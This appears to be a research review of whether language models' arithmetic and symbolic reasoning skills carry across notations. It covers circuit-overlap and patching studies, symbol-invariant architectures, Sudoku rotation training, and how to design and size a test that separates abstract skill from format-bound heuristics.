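An overlap of 0.145 means that the numeral and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005 by chance. The models did best in the formats with the most overlap. Some of the difference between circuits may come from writing the answer, because a model needs different output neurons to produce the first part of an Italian word than to produce a numeral, even if it adds the same way in both cases.

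The correlation across models could also have other explanations, since a generally better model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap. Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. de Varda and colleagues did this by measuring how strongly each worded problem engaged the numeral circuit. In English, 12 of the 13 models were significantly more likely to answer a problem correctly when it engaged the circuit more. The median correlation was 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in success. It was 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

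The models almost always failed on problems that barely engaged the numeral circuit. They did better on problems that engaged it strongly, but still often failed. Using the circuit therefore seems close to necessary for these models to solve a problem, but not sufficient.

A check with real patching supported the estimates. The researchers gave a model the version with swapped signs but set the numeral circuit's neurons to their values from the original. This shifted the model's preference towards its original answer, generally more so for problems the model had solved. The correlation between the size of the shift and whether the model had solved the problem was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than when they patched random neurons.

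Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty about the first token of its answer is a simpler signal than circuit engagement, and it predicted success at least as well. Uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in success in English and 20.4% in Spanish, while engagement accounted for 11.0% and 5.3%. Adding engagement to uncertainty still improved the predictions, so engagement captures something beyond the model's confidence.

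When de Varda and colleagues balanced the samples so that Llama 3.1 8B had solved 80% of the problems in every format, the circuit found with any one format predicted success in all the others. A circuit found using only numeral problems the model had failed predicted almost nothing, although that sample was a quarter the size of the sample of solved problems. Success in different formats seems to depend partly on the same neurons, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know which algorithm those neurons carry out.

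### Swapping one circuit for another

If numerals and number words really share a computation, a circuit located with one should also work for the other. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this with calculations such as 2 × 12 + 3. Their circuits consisted of the most important 2.5% of connections between components. They kept these connections working normally and gave all the others their activity from a different problem. The table shows the faithfulness of several circuits on the two kinds of calculation:

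| Circuit located with | Llama 3.1 8B, numerals | Llama 3.1 8B, words | Qwen3-8B, numerals | Qwen3-8B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in numerals | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Calculation in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

In these two models, the arithmetic circuit found with numerals worked nearly as well on number words as the circuit found with words, and vice versa. The answers were numerals in one notation and words in the other, so the circuits must share more than the neurons for writing a particular token. Transfer was less even in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where the word circuit recovered only 63% as much on numerals as the numeral circuit did.

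The last two rows show how much of this recovery has little to do with calculation. Spelling out 2 × 12 + 3 as "two times twelve plus three" requires no arithmetic, yet the circuit for that task recovered 71% to 82% as much as the proper arithmetic circuits. Even the grammar circuit recovered at least 40%. Part of every circuit probably handles general work, such as moving information to the end of the prompt. The difference between the first two rows and the others is better evidence of shared arithmetic than the first two rows alone.

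Kisako and colleagues also found low structural overlap between most circuits, even where one could partly perform another's function. A few connections can matter more than many others, which is another reason not to judge sharing by counting shared components.

### A heuristic need not be format-bound

A "bag of heuristics" can be an abstract skill, though people often treat the two as opposites, because a heuristic can work on quantities instead of symbols. Suppose one group of neurons estimates that 47 + 38 is between 80 and 89, and another finds that a sum of numbers ending in 7 and 8 ends in 5. Together they give 85 without doing column addition. If the model first converts "forty-seven" and 47 into the same internal form, both rules will work in words as well as in digits.

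Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Baeumel and colleagues describe it as one pathway that estimates the size of a sum and another that finds its last digit.

How a solver calculates and which notations it can use are therefore separate questions:

| Method | Works only with familiar digits | Works in any notation it can read |
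|---|---|---|
| Complete algorithm | The toy column adder | The toy general adder |
| Partial rules | Rules that respond to particular digit strings | Rules that respond to the quantities |

The neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied seem mostly to implement heuristics that are shared across formats, at least the three tested. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons that the procedure could classify followed exactly the same types of rule in every format, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was only 20% to 25% for the other operations, though still well above chance. A skill built on heuristics may therefore work in several formats, so finding a circuit that does so doesn't show that it contains a complete algorithm.

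### Where small changes to word problems go wrong

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) traced failures on longer problems. They rewrote 677 GSM8K problems, changing people's names in 341 and rewording numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They then gave the original and rewritten versions to three open models. The table shows the break rates.

| Model | New names (%) | Reworded numbers (%) | All (%) |
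|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

Han and colleagues do not report repair rates, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown for most of these figures. Mistral's 63.1% is an exception, because the model must have solved at least 63.1% of those originals and at most 36.9% of the rewrites. This is a surprisingly large drop from replacing a dollar sign with the word "dollars". The scoring could have contributed, for instance if the new wording led the model to answer "18 dollars" and the software accepted only "18".

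To find where the two versions diverged, the researchers converted the internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. In Mistral, the top prediction first differed at layer 9.1 on average for problems that broke and at layer 11.6 for the rest. The gap was about two layers in the other models too. It was significant but too small to predict failures well. A second measure, which tracked whether the versions kept moving apart in later layers, did slightly better in two of the models. In the best case, it ranked a broken problem above an unbroken one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

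Han and colleagues then patched activations from the original problem into 60 failed cases per model, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. But each category is based on a single model, and other differences between the models could explain the results. For example, Llama 3 encodes numbers of up to three digits as one token, while the other two models encode each digit as a separate token.

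In Qwen, removing one layer's block of neurons corrected 29 of the 60 failures, whereas patching had corrected none. A failure counted as corrected if the removal worked at any of the 28 layers, so some of these corrections could be due to chance. Applying the same procedure to errors unrelated to a rewrite would show how often it corrects errors in general.

The researchers also tried to repair the failures more generally by retraining a few layers or adding an average correction to the model's activity. The best method recovered 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Patching did much better for Llama because it used activity from a correct run of the same problem. As with the transfer from code to symbols, a successful patch may supply part of the answer without identifying a fault that could be fixed for all problems.

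These problems also take several steps, but the internal analysis covered only the answer position. A model could have made its mistake much earlier, while writing out its reasoning.

### From small models to the strongest

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Larger models may share more of their computation between notations. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has more than twice the proportion of features shared between languages as a smaller model, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as largeness. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes the same addition circuitry operating in very different contexts.

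This is encouraging evidence for abstraction, but Lindsey and colleagues claim to show only that such mechanisms exist, not how the model usually works. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a simplified replacement for the model, so they had to confirm the resulting predictions by intervening on the original. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and outside researchers cannot run such interventions on the strongest commercial models without access to their weights.

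The arithmetic experiments examined answers produced without intermediate steps, so their results are harder to apply to models that reason in writing. Such a model can rewrite "quarantaquattro più ventidue" as 44 + 22 and then use its numeral circuit. Low overlap while it reads the Italian would no longer imply a wrong answer, because the model calculates later, in numerals. Researchers would have to examine the model both when it converts the problem and when it calculates.

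The notations in these studies were also fairly familiar. None of the experiments used invented symbols with a key, or Balinese numerals, which some models can convert almost perfectly but cannot add. Researchers could patch in activity from a solved sum in ordinary digits to test whether the model then adds correctly. Transferring activity between different problems could show whether the numbers reach the adding circuit.

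## Can training or architecture make a skill independent of notation?

Researchers have tried to remove sensitivity to notation by training models on many presentations of each problem, or by designing networks whose output doesn't change under certain changes of notation. In both cases, the most informative test uses presentations that did not appear in training, because good results on the trained ones may only mean that the model has learned more formats. If the gain carries over to new presentations, the model has learned something more general.

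### Random vectors for names

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns in training. The embeddings of "x" and "k" may differ in ways unrelated to their roles in a formula, and a symbol that never occurred in training has no learned embedding. *G-RRM* (2026) points out that shuffling the known symbols during training doesn't help with such a symbol.

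Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, changed the embeddings themselves. One of their tasks used linear temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. The formula

a ∧ X b

means that a is true now and b is true at the next step. The model has to write a sequence of steps that satisfies the formula, such as "a; b; {1}", where {1} means that anything may happen from then on. With the names c and d, the formula becomes c ∧ X d and the matching answer is "c; d; {1}".

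In their method, the embedding of each name has a shared part and a random part:

| Name | Shared part | Random part at one training step | Random part at the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Same for all names | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| b | Same for all names | −1, −1, 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 |

The model learns the shared part, which marks a token as a name. The random part only distinguishes names from each other, and it keeps changing, so the model can't attach a lasting meaning to it. To add the name c after training, the researchers give it the shared part and an unused random part.

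The models trained on formulas with up to five names and were tested on formulas with up to ten, some longer than any in training. The random-vector models solved 90.8% of the temporal problems and 77.7% of a set of propositional logic problems, in which the model must choose true or false for each name so that the whole formula is true. They beat models with ordinary embeddings, including one trained with randomly shuffled names.

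### One copy of the formula for each name

Random vectors make a model less sensitive to names but don't guarantee that renaming has no effect. The design that Işık and Li published in January 2026 does guarantee it. Their symbol-invariant Transformer makes one copy of the formula for each name. In each copy, ● stands for that name and ○ for any other:

| | a ∧ X b | c ∧ X d |
|---|---|---|
| Copy for the first name | ● ∧ X ○ | ● ∧ X ○ |
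| Copy for the second name | ○ ∧ X ● | ○ ∧ X ● |

The two formulas produce identical copies, so the network does the same calculations for both. It processes every copy with the same weights. It also averages the copies so they can share information, but at each name's position it keeps the result from that name's own copy. When it writes the answer, it scores an ordinary symbol, such as a semicolon, by averaging over all copies, and takes the score for a name from that name's copy.

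Swapping a and b in the input only changes the order of the copies, and an average doesn't depend on order. The output therefore has a and b swapped too, so the model is equivariant. An unfamiliar name is no harder for this model than a familiar one, and the only new difficulty is having more names at once than in training.

On propositional logic, the model trained on problems with up to five names. It solved 97.9% of validation problems with up to five names and 97.6% of those with up to ten. An ordinary model trained on ten names solved 87.9% of the ten-name set. Işık and Li's model solved 95.1% of a separate test with up to ten names, which is a fairer measure because they used the ten-name validation set to choose their design.

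On temporal logic, the new design had little advantage. The original training data contained only one formula without names and relatively few with one name. After Işık and Li added more such formulas, all the methods did about equally well. Part of random vectors' earlier advantage on temporal logic may therefore have come from this gap in the data.

Another experiment deliberately taught models a bad habit by renaming the training problems so that names always first appeared in the answers in the same order. The researchers then tested the models on normal problems. To measure consistency, they renamed each problem in every possible way, undid the renaming in the answers, and counted how many different answers remained. Scores range from 0%, when every renaming gave a different answer, to 100%, when they all gave the same one. The consistency figures are for formulas with five names.

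| Method | Propositional, correct (%) | Propositional, consistent (%) | Temporal, correct (%) | Temporal, consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 41.6 | 10.7 | 34.1 | 40.9 |
| Names shuffled in training | 93.9 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Random vectors | 93.3 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| Symbol-invariant | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

Shuffling the names in training removed most of the damage, at least for names the model had trained on. The symbol-invariant model is guaranteed to give the same answer when the names change, but it still got about 2% of the problems wrong.

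A model can also be accurate without being consistent. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the propositional problems but scored 1% on consistency, partly because many formulas have several right answers. For "a or b", a model could always set a to true, even after the names are swapped, and be right both times but inconsistent. Işık and Li also turned off its reasoning for the consistency test, so the two figures come from different conditions.

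The guarantee has practical drawbacks. Each extra name adds another copy, which would take a lot of computation for a program with hundreds of variables, and the model can't produce a name that isn't in the input. Someone also has to specify which symbols are interchangeable. That is easy in logic but harder in ordinary text, where names often carry information. All these results come from specialised networks with about three million parameters or fewer. Işık and Li converted trained networks to a simplified version of the design, and these performed about as well as networks trained from scratch with that version, but they were equally small.

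*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Sudoku. Its network has only two million parameters and gives every digit the same embedding. After training only on 9×9 boards, the network could also solve 4×4, 16×16 and 25×25 boards. A network with a separate embedding for each digit can't represent the larger boards, because they need symbols that never occur on a 9×9 board.

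### Symbols that change meaning in every example

Training data can also prevent a network from relying on fixed meanings for symbols. For *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained small transformers on products in finite groups, which are sets with a multiplication that follows certain rules. Sixteen symbols stood for the groups' elements, and the researchers reassigned them at random in every training sequence, so the network had to work out each symbol's role from the other products in the sequence. For example, if dc = c, then d must be the identity element, which leaves everything unchanged, so dp = p.

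The main network was nearly perfect even on problems where it couldn't copy the answer from an earlier product, and on groups it had not seen in training. It had learned to recognise identity elements and rule out impossible answers. It was much weaker at chaining several products together, with about 60% accuracy on problems designed to test this.

There are 518,918,400 ways to write an eight-element group using symbols from a set of sixteen, so storing a separate table for every notation would be impractical. The results are good evidence that varied training can produce rules about relations. But the experiment used the same sixteen symbols throughout, so it doesn't show how the network would handle a new one.

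### Rotated Sudoku boards

Hong and colleagues, who found that orientation had a large effect on Sudoku performance, also tried to remove this sensitivity through training. They further trained LLaDA-8B on Sudoku boards, either in their original orientation or in all eight rotations and reflections.

They also varied which cells were blank. In one method, a solver worked through each puzzle and saved the board after each round of deductions. The model then had to fill in all the remaining cells of these partly solved boards. As a control, the researchers used the same puzzles with the same number of blank cells, but chose the cells at random. These are the all-view accuracies on 500 test boards:

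| Training boards | Original orientation (%) | All eight orientations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| Matched random blanks | 47.0 | 52.6 |
| Partly solved boards | 74.8 | 86.1 |

Adding rotations and reflections to ordinary training slightly lowered all-view accuracy. Adding them raised it by 5.6 points when training used matched random blanks and by 11.3 points, or 5.7 points more, when it used partly solved boards. This 5.7-point difference is less certain than the much larger effect of the partly solved boards, because it comes from single training runs that did not all stop at the same point.

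Most of the improvement in all-view accuracy is what one would expect from a model that simply solves more boards. Average accuracy rose from 88.2% with ordinary training to 96.6% with the combination. If failures in different orientations were independent, all-view accuracy would rise from about 37% to 76%, a gain of 39 points, and the actual gain was 38. The best model also remained somewhat sensitive to orientation. It gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 12.8% of boards across the eight orientations, but on none when it attempted the same orientation eight times.

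Experiments on smaller models, with several training runs each, confirm that rotations help more with partly solved boards than with random blanks. In models with 100 million parameters, rotations and reflections lowered average success by 1.0 point with random blanks and raised it by 1.4 points with partly solved boards. The difference between the two effects was 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.0), and 1.5 points in models with 50 million parameters. But random blanks without rotations did slightly better than partly solved boards with rotations at both sizes, by 0.7 and 0.5 points.

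Hong and colleagues offer an explanation for the interaction. Boards saved from the same puzzle tend to push a model's weights in a similar direction, which partly depends on the orientation. These pushes add up if the puzzle always appears in one orientation, but cancel if it gets a new random orientation each time. To test this, the researchers varied how often each puzzle got a new orientation and measured stability, defined as the success rate in a puzzle's worst orientation divided by the rate in its best. On this measure, the extra benefit of rotations with partly solved boards rose from 0.1 points with fixed orientations to 4.3 points with a new one each time.

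In other tests, the method raised average success but did not make it more stable. On mazes, with rotations in both groups, training on partly solved examples raised average success from 92.0% to 94.1%, but success rates varied slightly more between orientations. When the researchers relabelled the Sudoku digits instead of rotating the boards, the combination raised average success from 41.8% to 47.2%, but the ratio of worst to best did not change.

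The 8-billion-parameter model was trained and tested in the same eight orientations, so its score of 86.1% is not evidence of transfer to new notation. The model that practised on partly solved boards in one orientation is more informative, because it gained 27 points in all-view accuracy without training on the other seven. However, a rotated Sudoku board is still a Sudoku board and isn't unfamiliar in the way Balinese numerals are. This may also explain why adding rotations to ordinary training helped so little.

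### What a row-by-row encoding can't represent

A language model reads a Sudoku board as a sequence of 81 cells, one row after another. RoPE, the usual position encoding, gives an attention head the distance between two cells in that sequence. A cell's right-hand neighbour is 1 place later and the cell below it is 9 places later. Rotating the board a quarter turn swaps these two kinds of neighbour, so a head that respected the board's symmetries would have to treat distances of 1 and 9 alike.

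Other distances are ambiguous even without rotating the board. A distance of 8 can lead to the far end of the same row or to the cell diagonally below and to the left. A reflection moves that diagonal neighbour to the other side, at a distance of 10, so the head must treat 8 and 10 alike too. Hong and colleagues prove that all such links together merge the 161 possible distances into three groups: zero, other even numbers and odd numbers. A head limited to these groups couldn't tell from position alone whether two cells were in the same row. RoPE distinguishes between distances within a group, so it doesn't respect all the symmetries.

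The theorem applies to a single attention head that can see the whole board. A complete network has many heads and layers and could still learn to treat all orientations alike. In a small trial, the researchers replaced RoPE's distances with the number of rows and columns between two cells, ignoring direction and the order of the two numbers. In a model with 10 million parameters, average success rose from 19.0% to 28.9%, and the ratio of the success rate in the worst orientation to that in the best rose from 0.13 to 0.22. Because the new model also solved more boards overall, the trial doesn't show whether the higher ratio came from greater stability across orientations or greater skill.

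### Tests on formats and wordings left out of training

Few studies have trained language models on varied notation and then tested them on notation left out of training. The closest experiments concern question formats, token boundaries and wording, not numerals or variable names.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, wrote each question in four formats and trained GLM4-9B on either multiple choice alone or all four. They tested it on new questions:

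| Test format | Before training (%) | Trained on multiple choice (%) | Trained on all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| True or false | 62.6 | 63.5 | 77.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8 | 22.6 | 32.5 |
| Open question | 26.6 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| Right in all four | 12.1 | 12.1 | 19.6 |

Training on all four formats used about twice as many examples as the multiple-choice training, but a mixture the same size as the multiple-choice set still raised the last figure to at least 17.0%. The gain extended to new questions in the trained formats. The multiple-choice column shows that training on one format hardly helped with the other three, but Liu and colleagues did not train on three formats and test on the fourth. On a separate set of reasoning problems, training on all four raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points in any format.

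The evidence on token boundaries is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models robust to unusual tokenizations. But when Ghosh and Jyothi trained a model on text split into tokens in many different ways, the relative drop in its performance from random splits did not shrink.

*Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) has the most direct test of transfer to new wording. The researchers trained models to write music that met several constraints, then stated the same constraints in an English wording not used in training. The share of pieces that met all the constraints fell by 12 points for a model trained on a single wording and by 5 points for the untrained model, so training on one wording had made the model more sensitive to wording. When each training prompt used one of three wordings, the new wording no longer had a statistically significant effect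 (p = 0.31). This training improved transfer to an unseen wording, but it lowered performance by about 6 points on another set of problems. A new English wording is also a much smaller change than a new set of symbols.

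## How should a test that separates the two be built?

Researchers need to design the test to rule out misread symbols, harder problems, strict scoring and chance, because they often can't rule these out afterwards. Official guidance only partly helps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces draft advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on choosing objectives, running tests and reporting results. But a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results.

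### State the claim and its predictions

The first step is to state a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model can add two six-digit numbers in any place-value notation with ten digits, if it has a key" specifies both the skill and the notations it should cover, while "The model can add" is too vague.

The claim also needs to specify whether it covers only the tested notations or a wider set. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. Likewise, a claim about "any notation" has a wider margin of error because the tested notations are only a sample.

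The next step is to write down what each explanation predicts. If researchers wait for the results, they can fit an explanation to almost any pattern. For addition, the predictions might be:

| New sums | Abstract skill | Format-bound algorithm | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Familiar digits, harder carries | Right | Right | Wrong |
| New symbols with a key | Right, apart from misread symbols | Wrong, unless the model converts them first | Wrong |

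Hao and colleagues did something similar. They decided that a drop only after renaming would point to a weakness in how a model represents a problem, a drop only after kernel rewrites to a weakness in its planning, and a drop after both to a more general weakness. But their scheme did not account for chance or for harder problems, and both probably affected their results.

### Choose rewrites that a program or a reader can check

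Metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's output changes when its input does, offers a way to define a valid rewrite. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, who wanted to test programs whose correct output is hard to determine. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same output for x and −x, and a tester can check this for millions of numbers without knowing any of the squares.

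Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that the relation has to be a necessary condition of correct behaviour. For a change of digits, that condition is equivariance, so if a model's two answers don't match after translation, at least one must be wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). In about 27% of them, the outputs had the required relation even though the answer to the original input was wrong. A test of skill therefore has to check the outputs against an answer key as well as check the relation between them.

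Faulty rewrites can also make a model appear to fail when it hasn't. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 apparent failures by hand and found that only 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed too much or too little. One rewrite that was meant to add a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

Exact rewrites avoid most of these false alarms. If a program replaces digits with symbols, it can also convert them back and compare the result with the original. A logic solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent. For code, researchers can run both versions, although this shows only that they agree on the inputs tried.

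When a test rewords a problem, independent readers should solve both versions without seeing the official answer, because a reader who only judges whether the two texts look similar may miss a change in the mathematics. Researchers should discard disputed pairs before any model attempts them, because afterwards they may be tempted to discard the results they dislike.

The rewrites should range from common notations to ones the model has never seen. For numerals, the series could run from ordinary digits through Devanagari, Tamil and Balinese to invented symbols. A gradual decline in accuracy would suggest that familiarity matters, while a drop only with the invented symbols would suggest that the model has trouble using the key that defines them. Each rewrite should change only one thing, so that researchers can tell what caused a failure.

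### Match the difficulty and score fairly

The two versions should be equally hard in every way except notation. The numbers should be the same size, since larger numbers explain part of the drop that some models showed on GSM-Symbolic. The texts should also have similar lengths and token counts. If researchers can't match the tokens, they can vary them separately in familiar notation to measure their effect.

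The scoring should accept a correct answer in any format, including ordinary digits when the question uses other symbols. Otherwise, a model that adds correctly but doesn't convert its answer back into those symbols will appear unable to add. Refusals, empty answers and answers that hit the length limit should be counted separately from wrong sums because they have different causes.

Researchers also need a repeat control, even if they turn off a model's random choices, because hardware and software differences can still change the output, as the survey by Zheng and colleagues notes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against turning randomness down just to get steadier scores. If a model has a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, always taking its most likely answer makes it right every time, while at 49% it would be wrong every time. A small effect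 of notation could therefore look like a complete failure. It is better to keep the model's usual settings and run more problems.

### Addition with ten invented digits

Six-digit addition is a good test case because a program can generate and check any number of problems. About 320 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers have a six-digit sum, so a model could have memorised at most a tiny share of them. Restricting the test to six-digit answers also avoids the extra errors that some models make when the answer is longer than the numbers being added.

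The symbols from the earlier toy example, ◇ ◆ ○ ● △ ▲ □ ■ ☆ ★, can serve as digits. In this design, a program draws 700 sums and gives each one a new random key. The results then don't depend on one particular key, and no model can have learned it in training. These are the six conditions, using the key in which the symbols stand for 0 to 9 in order:

| Condition | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
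| Familiar digits | 3 1 4 1 5 9 + 2 7 1 8 2 8 | Basic skill |
| Familiar digits, repeated | The same sum again | Flips due to chance |
| New symbols with a key | ● ◆ △ ◆ ▲ ★ + ○ ■ ◆ ☆ ○ ☆ | Effect of the notation |
| New symbols after practice | The same sum, after 20 translated numbers | Effect of unfamiliarity |
| Translation alone | Convert ● ◆ △ ◆ ▲ ★ to 3 1 4 1 5 9 | Errors in reading and writing |
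| Familiar digits, harder carries | 2 7 1 8 2 8 + 3 2 8 1 7 5 | Reliability of the method |

The digits have spaces between them in every condition, which makes the token boundaries more alike. The prompts with familiar digits also contain a key, with entries such as "4 = 4", so that prompts in all conditions are about the same length. The model answers without writing out its reasoning.

The practice examples show numbers translated in both directions, using the same key as the sum, but include no addition. Solved additions would be worse practice because they could teach the model to add as well as to read the symbols.

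The translation condition uses the same numbers as the sums. The model converts both numbers into familiar digits and, in a separate prompt, converts the correct answer into symbols. A problem counts as translated only if all three conversions are right. Using all 700 sums measures translation accuracy much more precisely than a short list of numbers would. Reddy and colleagues tested translation with 30 numbers in each script. A model that converts all 30 correctly could still have an error rate of nearly 10%, which would mean misreading at least one number in about 18% of two-number sums.

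The harder carries test whether the model's method is reliable in familiar notation. In 271,828 + 328,175, a carry from the last column passes through every other column, and the answer is 600,003. If the final 5 were a 1, there would be no carries and the answer would be 599,999. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes how models write the leading digit first, so they have to account for the carry before they write any of the later digits. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts models that follow the full carrying procedure with models that find shortcuts, and long carries should cause more errors in models that use shortcuts.

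De Leeuw and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. Their four models solved 94% to 100% of the additions when they had a key and the digits were meaningless strings of letters. When the symbols were words that formed a question with a one-word answer, GPT-4o solved only 40%. But the study used five sums, each repeated ten times with each set of symbols, so GPT-4o could have scored 40% by always solving two sums and always failing the other three. The study also had no translation condition, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from misreading the key.

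### Reading the results

Here are invented results for three hypothetical models. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | 96 | 97 | 88 |
| Results that flip on repetition | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| New symbols with a key | 70 | 12 | 80 |
| New symbols after practice | 91 | 18 | 84 |
| Translation alone, with a key | 72 | 94 | 93 |
| Translation alone, after practice | 95 | 98 | 97 |
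| Familiar digits, harder carries | 94 | 95 | 41 |

None of the three relies on memorised answers, because such a model would fail nearly all the new sums in familiar digits. Multiplying a model's translation score by its accuracy in familiar digits gives the accuracy to expect if it adds equally well in both notations:

| Accuracy with new symbols | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
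| Expected with a key | 69 | 91 | 82 |
| Actual with a key | 70 | 12 | 80 |
| Expected after practice | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Actual after practice | 91 | 18 | 84 |

The expected figures are slightly pessimistic, since a model can answer in familiar digits and skip the last conversion.

Model A has an abstract skill but reads the symbols badly. Translation errors account for its entire 26-point drop in accuracy, and most of the drop disappears after practice that contains no addition. The drop alone could easily look like evidence of a format-bound heuristic.

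Model B probably has a format-bound algorithm. It reads the new symbols well and handles long carries in familiar digits, but it can hardly add in the new symbols. It would help to also have the model write down the two converted numbers before adding them. If its accuracy then rises to about 91%, its adding procedure works, but only on familiar digits. If it still fails, it may have trouble doing two tasks in one response.

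Model C's skill carries over to the new symbols, but its method is unreliable in any notation. The small drop from 88% to 80% is about as large as its translation errors would cause. Its main weakness is long carries, which suggests that it estimates them instead of working them out, and rewriting the digits would not have revealed this.

In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025), a version of the paper by Yan and colleagues, leading models solved 73.8% to 99.8% of ordinary additions, but accuracy fell to 7.5% when symbols replaced the digits. These figures resemble Model B's, but they would also fit a model that adds correctly while misreading most of the symbols. Only translation scores could distinguish the two cases.

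### How many problems are enough?

Suppose that 15% of results flip when the notation changes, and that researchers want to detect a drop of five points. That means 10% of problems break and 5% are repairs. If a break counts as −1, a repair as +1 and anything else as 0, the variance of the change is

0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475.

Miller's formula for paired results, with one answer to each version, is

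n = (z₁ + z₂)² × variance / drop².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 463.

McNemar's test with the continuity correction needs slightly more problems, about 490. Pairing greatly reduces the number needed. If researchers used different problems for the two notations, and accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, they would need about 1,090 problems for each notation.

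Other goals need different numbers:

| Goal | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a five-point drop, 80% chance | 463 |
| Detect a five-point drop, 90% chance | 620 |
| Detect a five-point drop, 80% chance, allowing for five comparisons | 690 |
| Show that any change is smaller than five points, 80% chance if there is none | 515 |
| Detect a drop of 2.5 points, 80% chance | 1,880 |

The 700 sums in the design are enough for all of these except the last.

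Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such analyses, re-examined a public ranking of models and found that, after correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

A study with too few problems can miss a real drop, so showing that a change is small requires its own test. Anyone who claims that notation makes no difference should decide beforehand how small an effect would count as none, then show that the true effect is probably within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method for doing this. The paper also compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference between them must be a false alarm.

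When new problems are easy to generate, adding more of them is a more efficient way to gain precision than running each problem several times. If two-thirds of the flips are due to chance, running each version four times would cut the number of problems needed from 463 to about 230, but would require about twice as many answers in total. Repetition makes more sense for competition problems, which are scarce.

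Extra presentations of the same problem don't count as extra problems. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages. Accounting for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large.

### Written reasoning and tools

Researchers disagree about whether the test should let a model write out its reasoning. Forbidding this shows whether the model can calculate in the new notation without written steps. But people normally use current models with reasoning turned on, so results without it may be a poor guide to how the models perform in practice.

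The effect of reasoning is also hard to predict. In De Leeuw and colleagues' hardest condition, where the symbols were words that formed a question, o1 solved 94% of the additions and GPT-4o solved 40%. But DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved only 40%, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 88%. Both o1 and R1 sometimes answered the question itself, for example by naming the capital of France, which GPT-4o and V3 never did.

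The test setup should depend on the claim. Researchers should use the model's usual settings to test whether people can rely on its answers, but ask for direct answers, or score conversion and addition separately, to test how it adds. Ideally, they should run both versions, plus a third with code if the model can run it, and report the results separately, along with the number of tokens used.

### The average or the worst presentation

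Hong and colleagues point out that gains on other problems don't help someone whose own problem the model no longer solves. This is a reason to report all-view accuracy or accuracy on the worst presentation.

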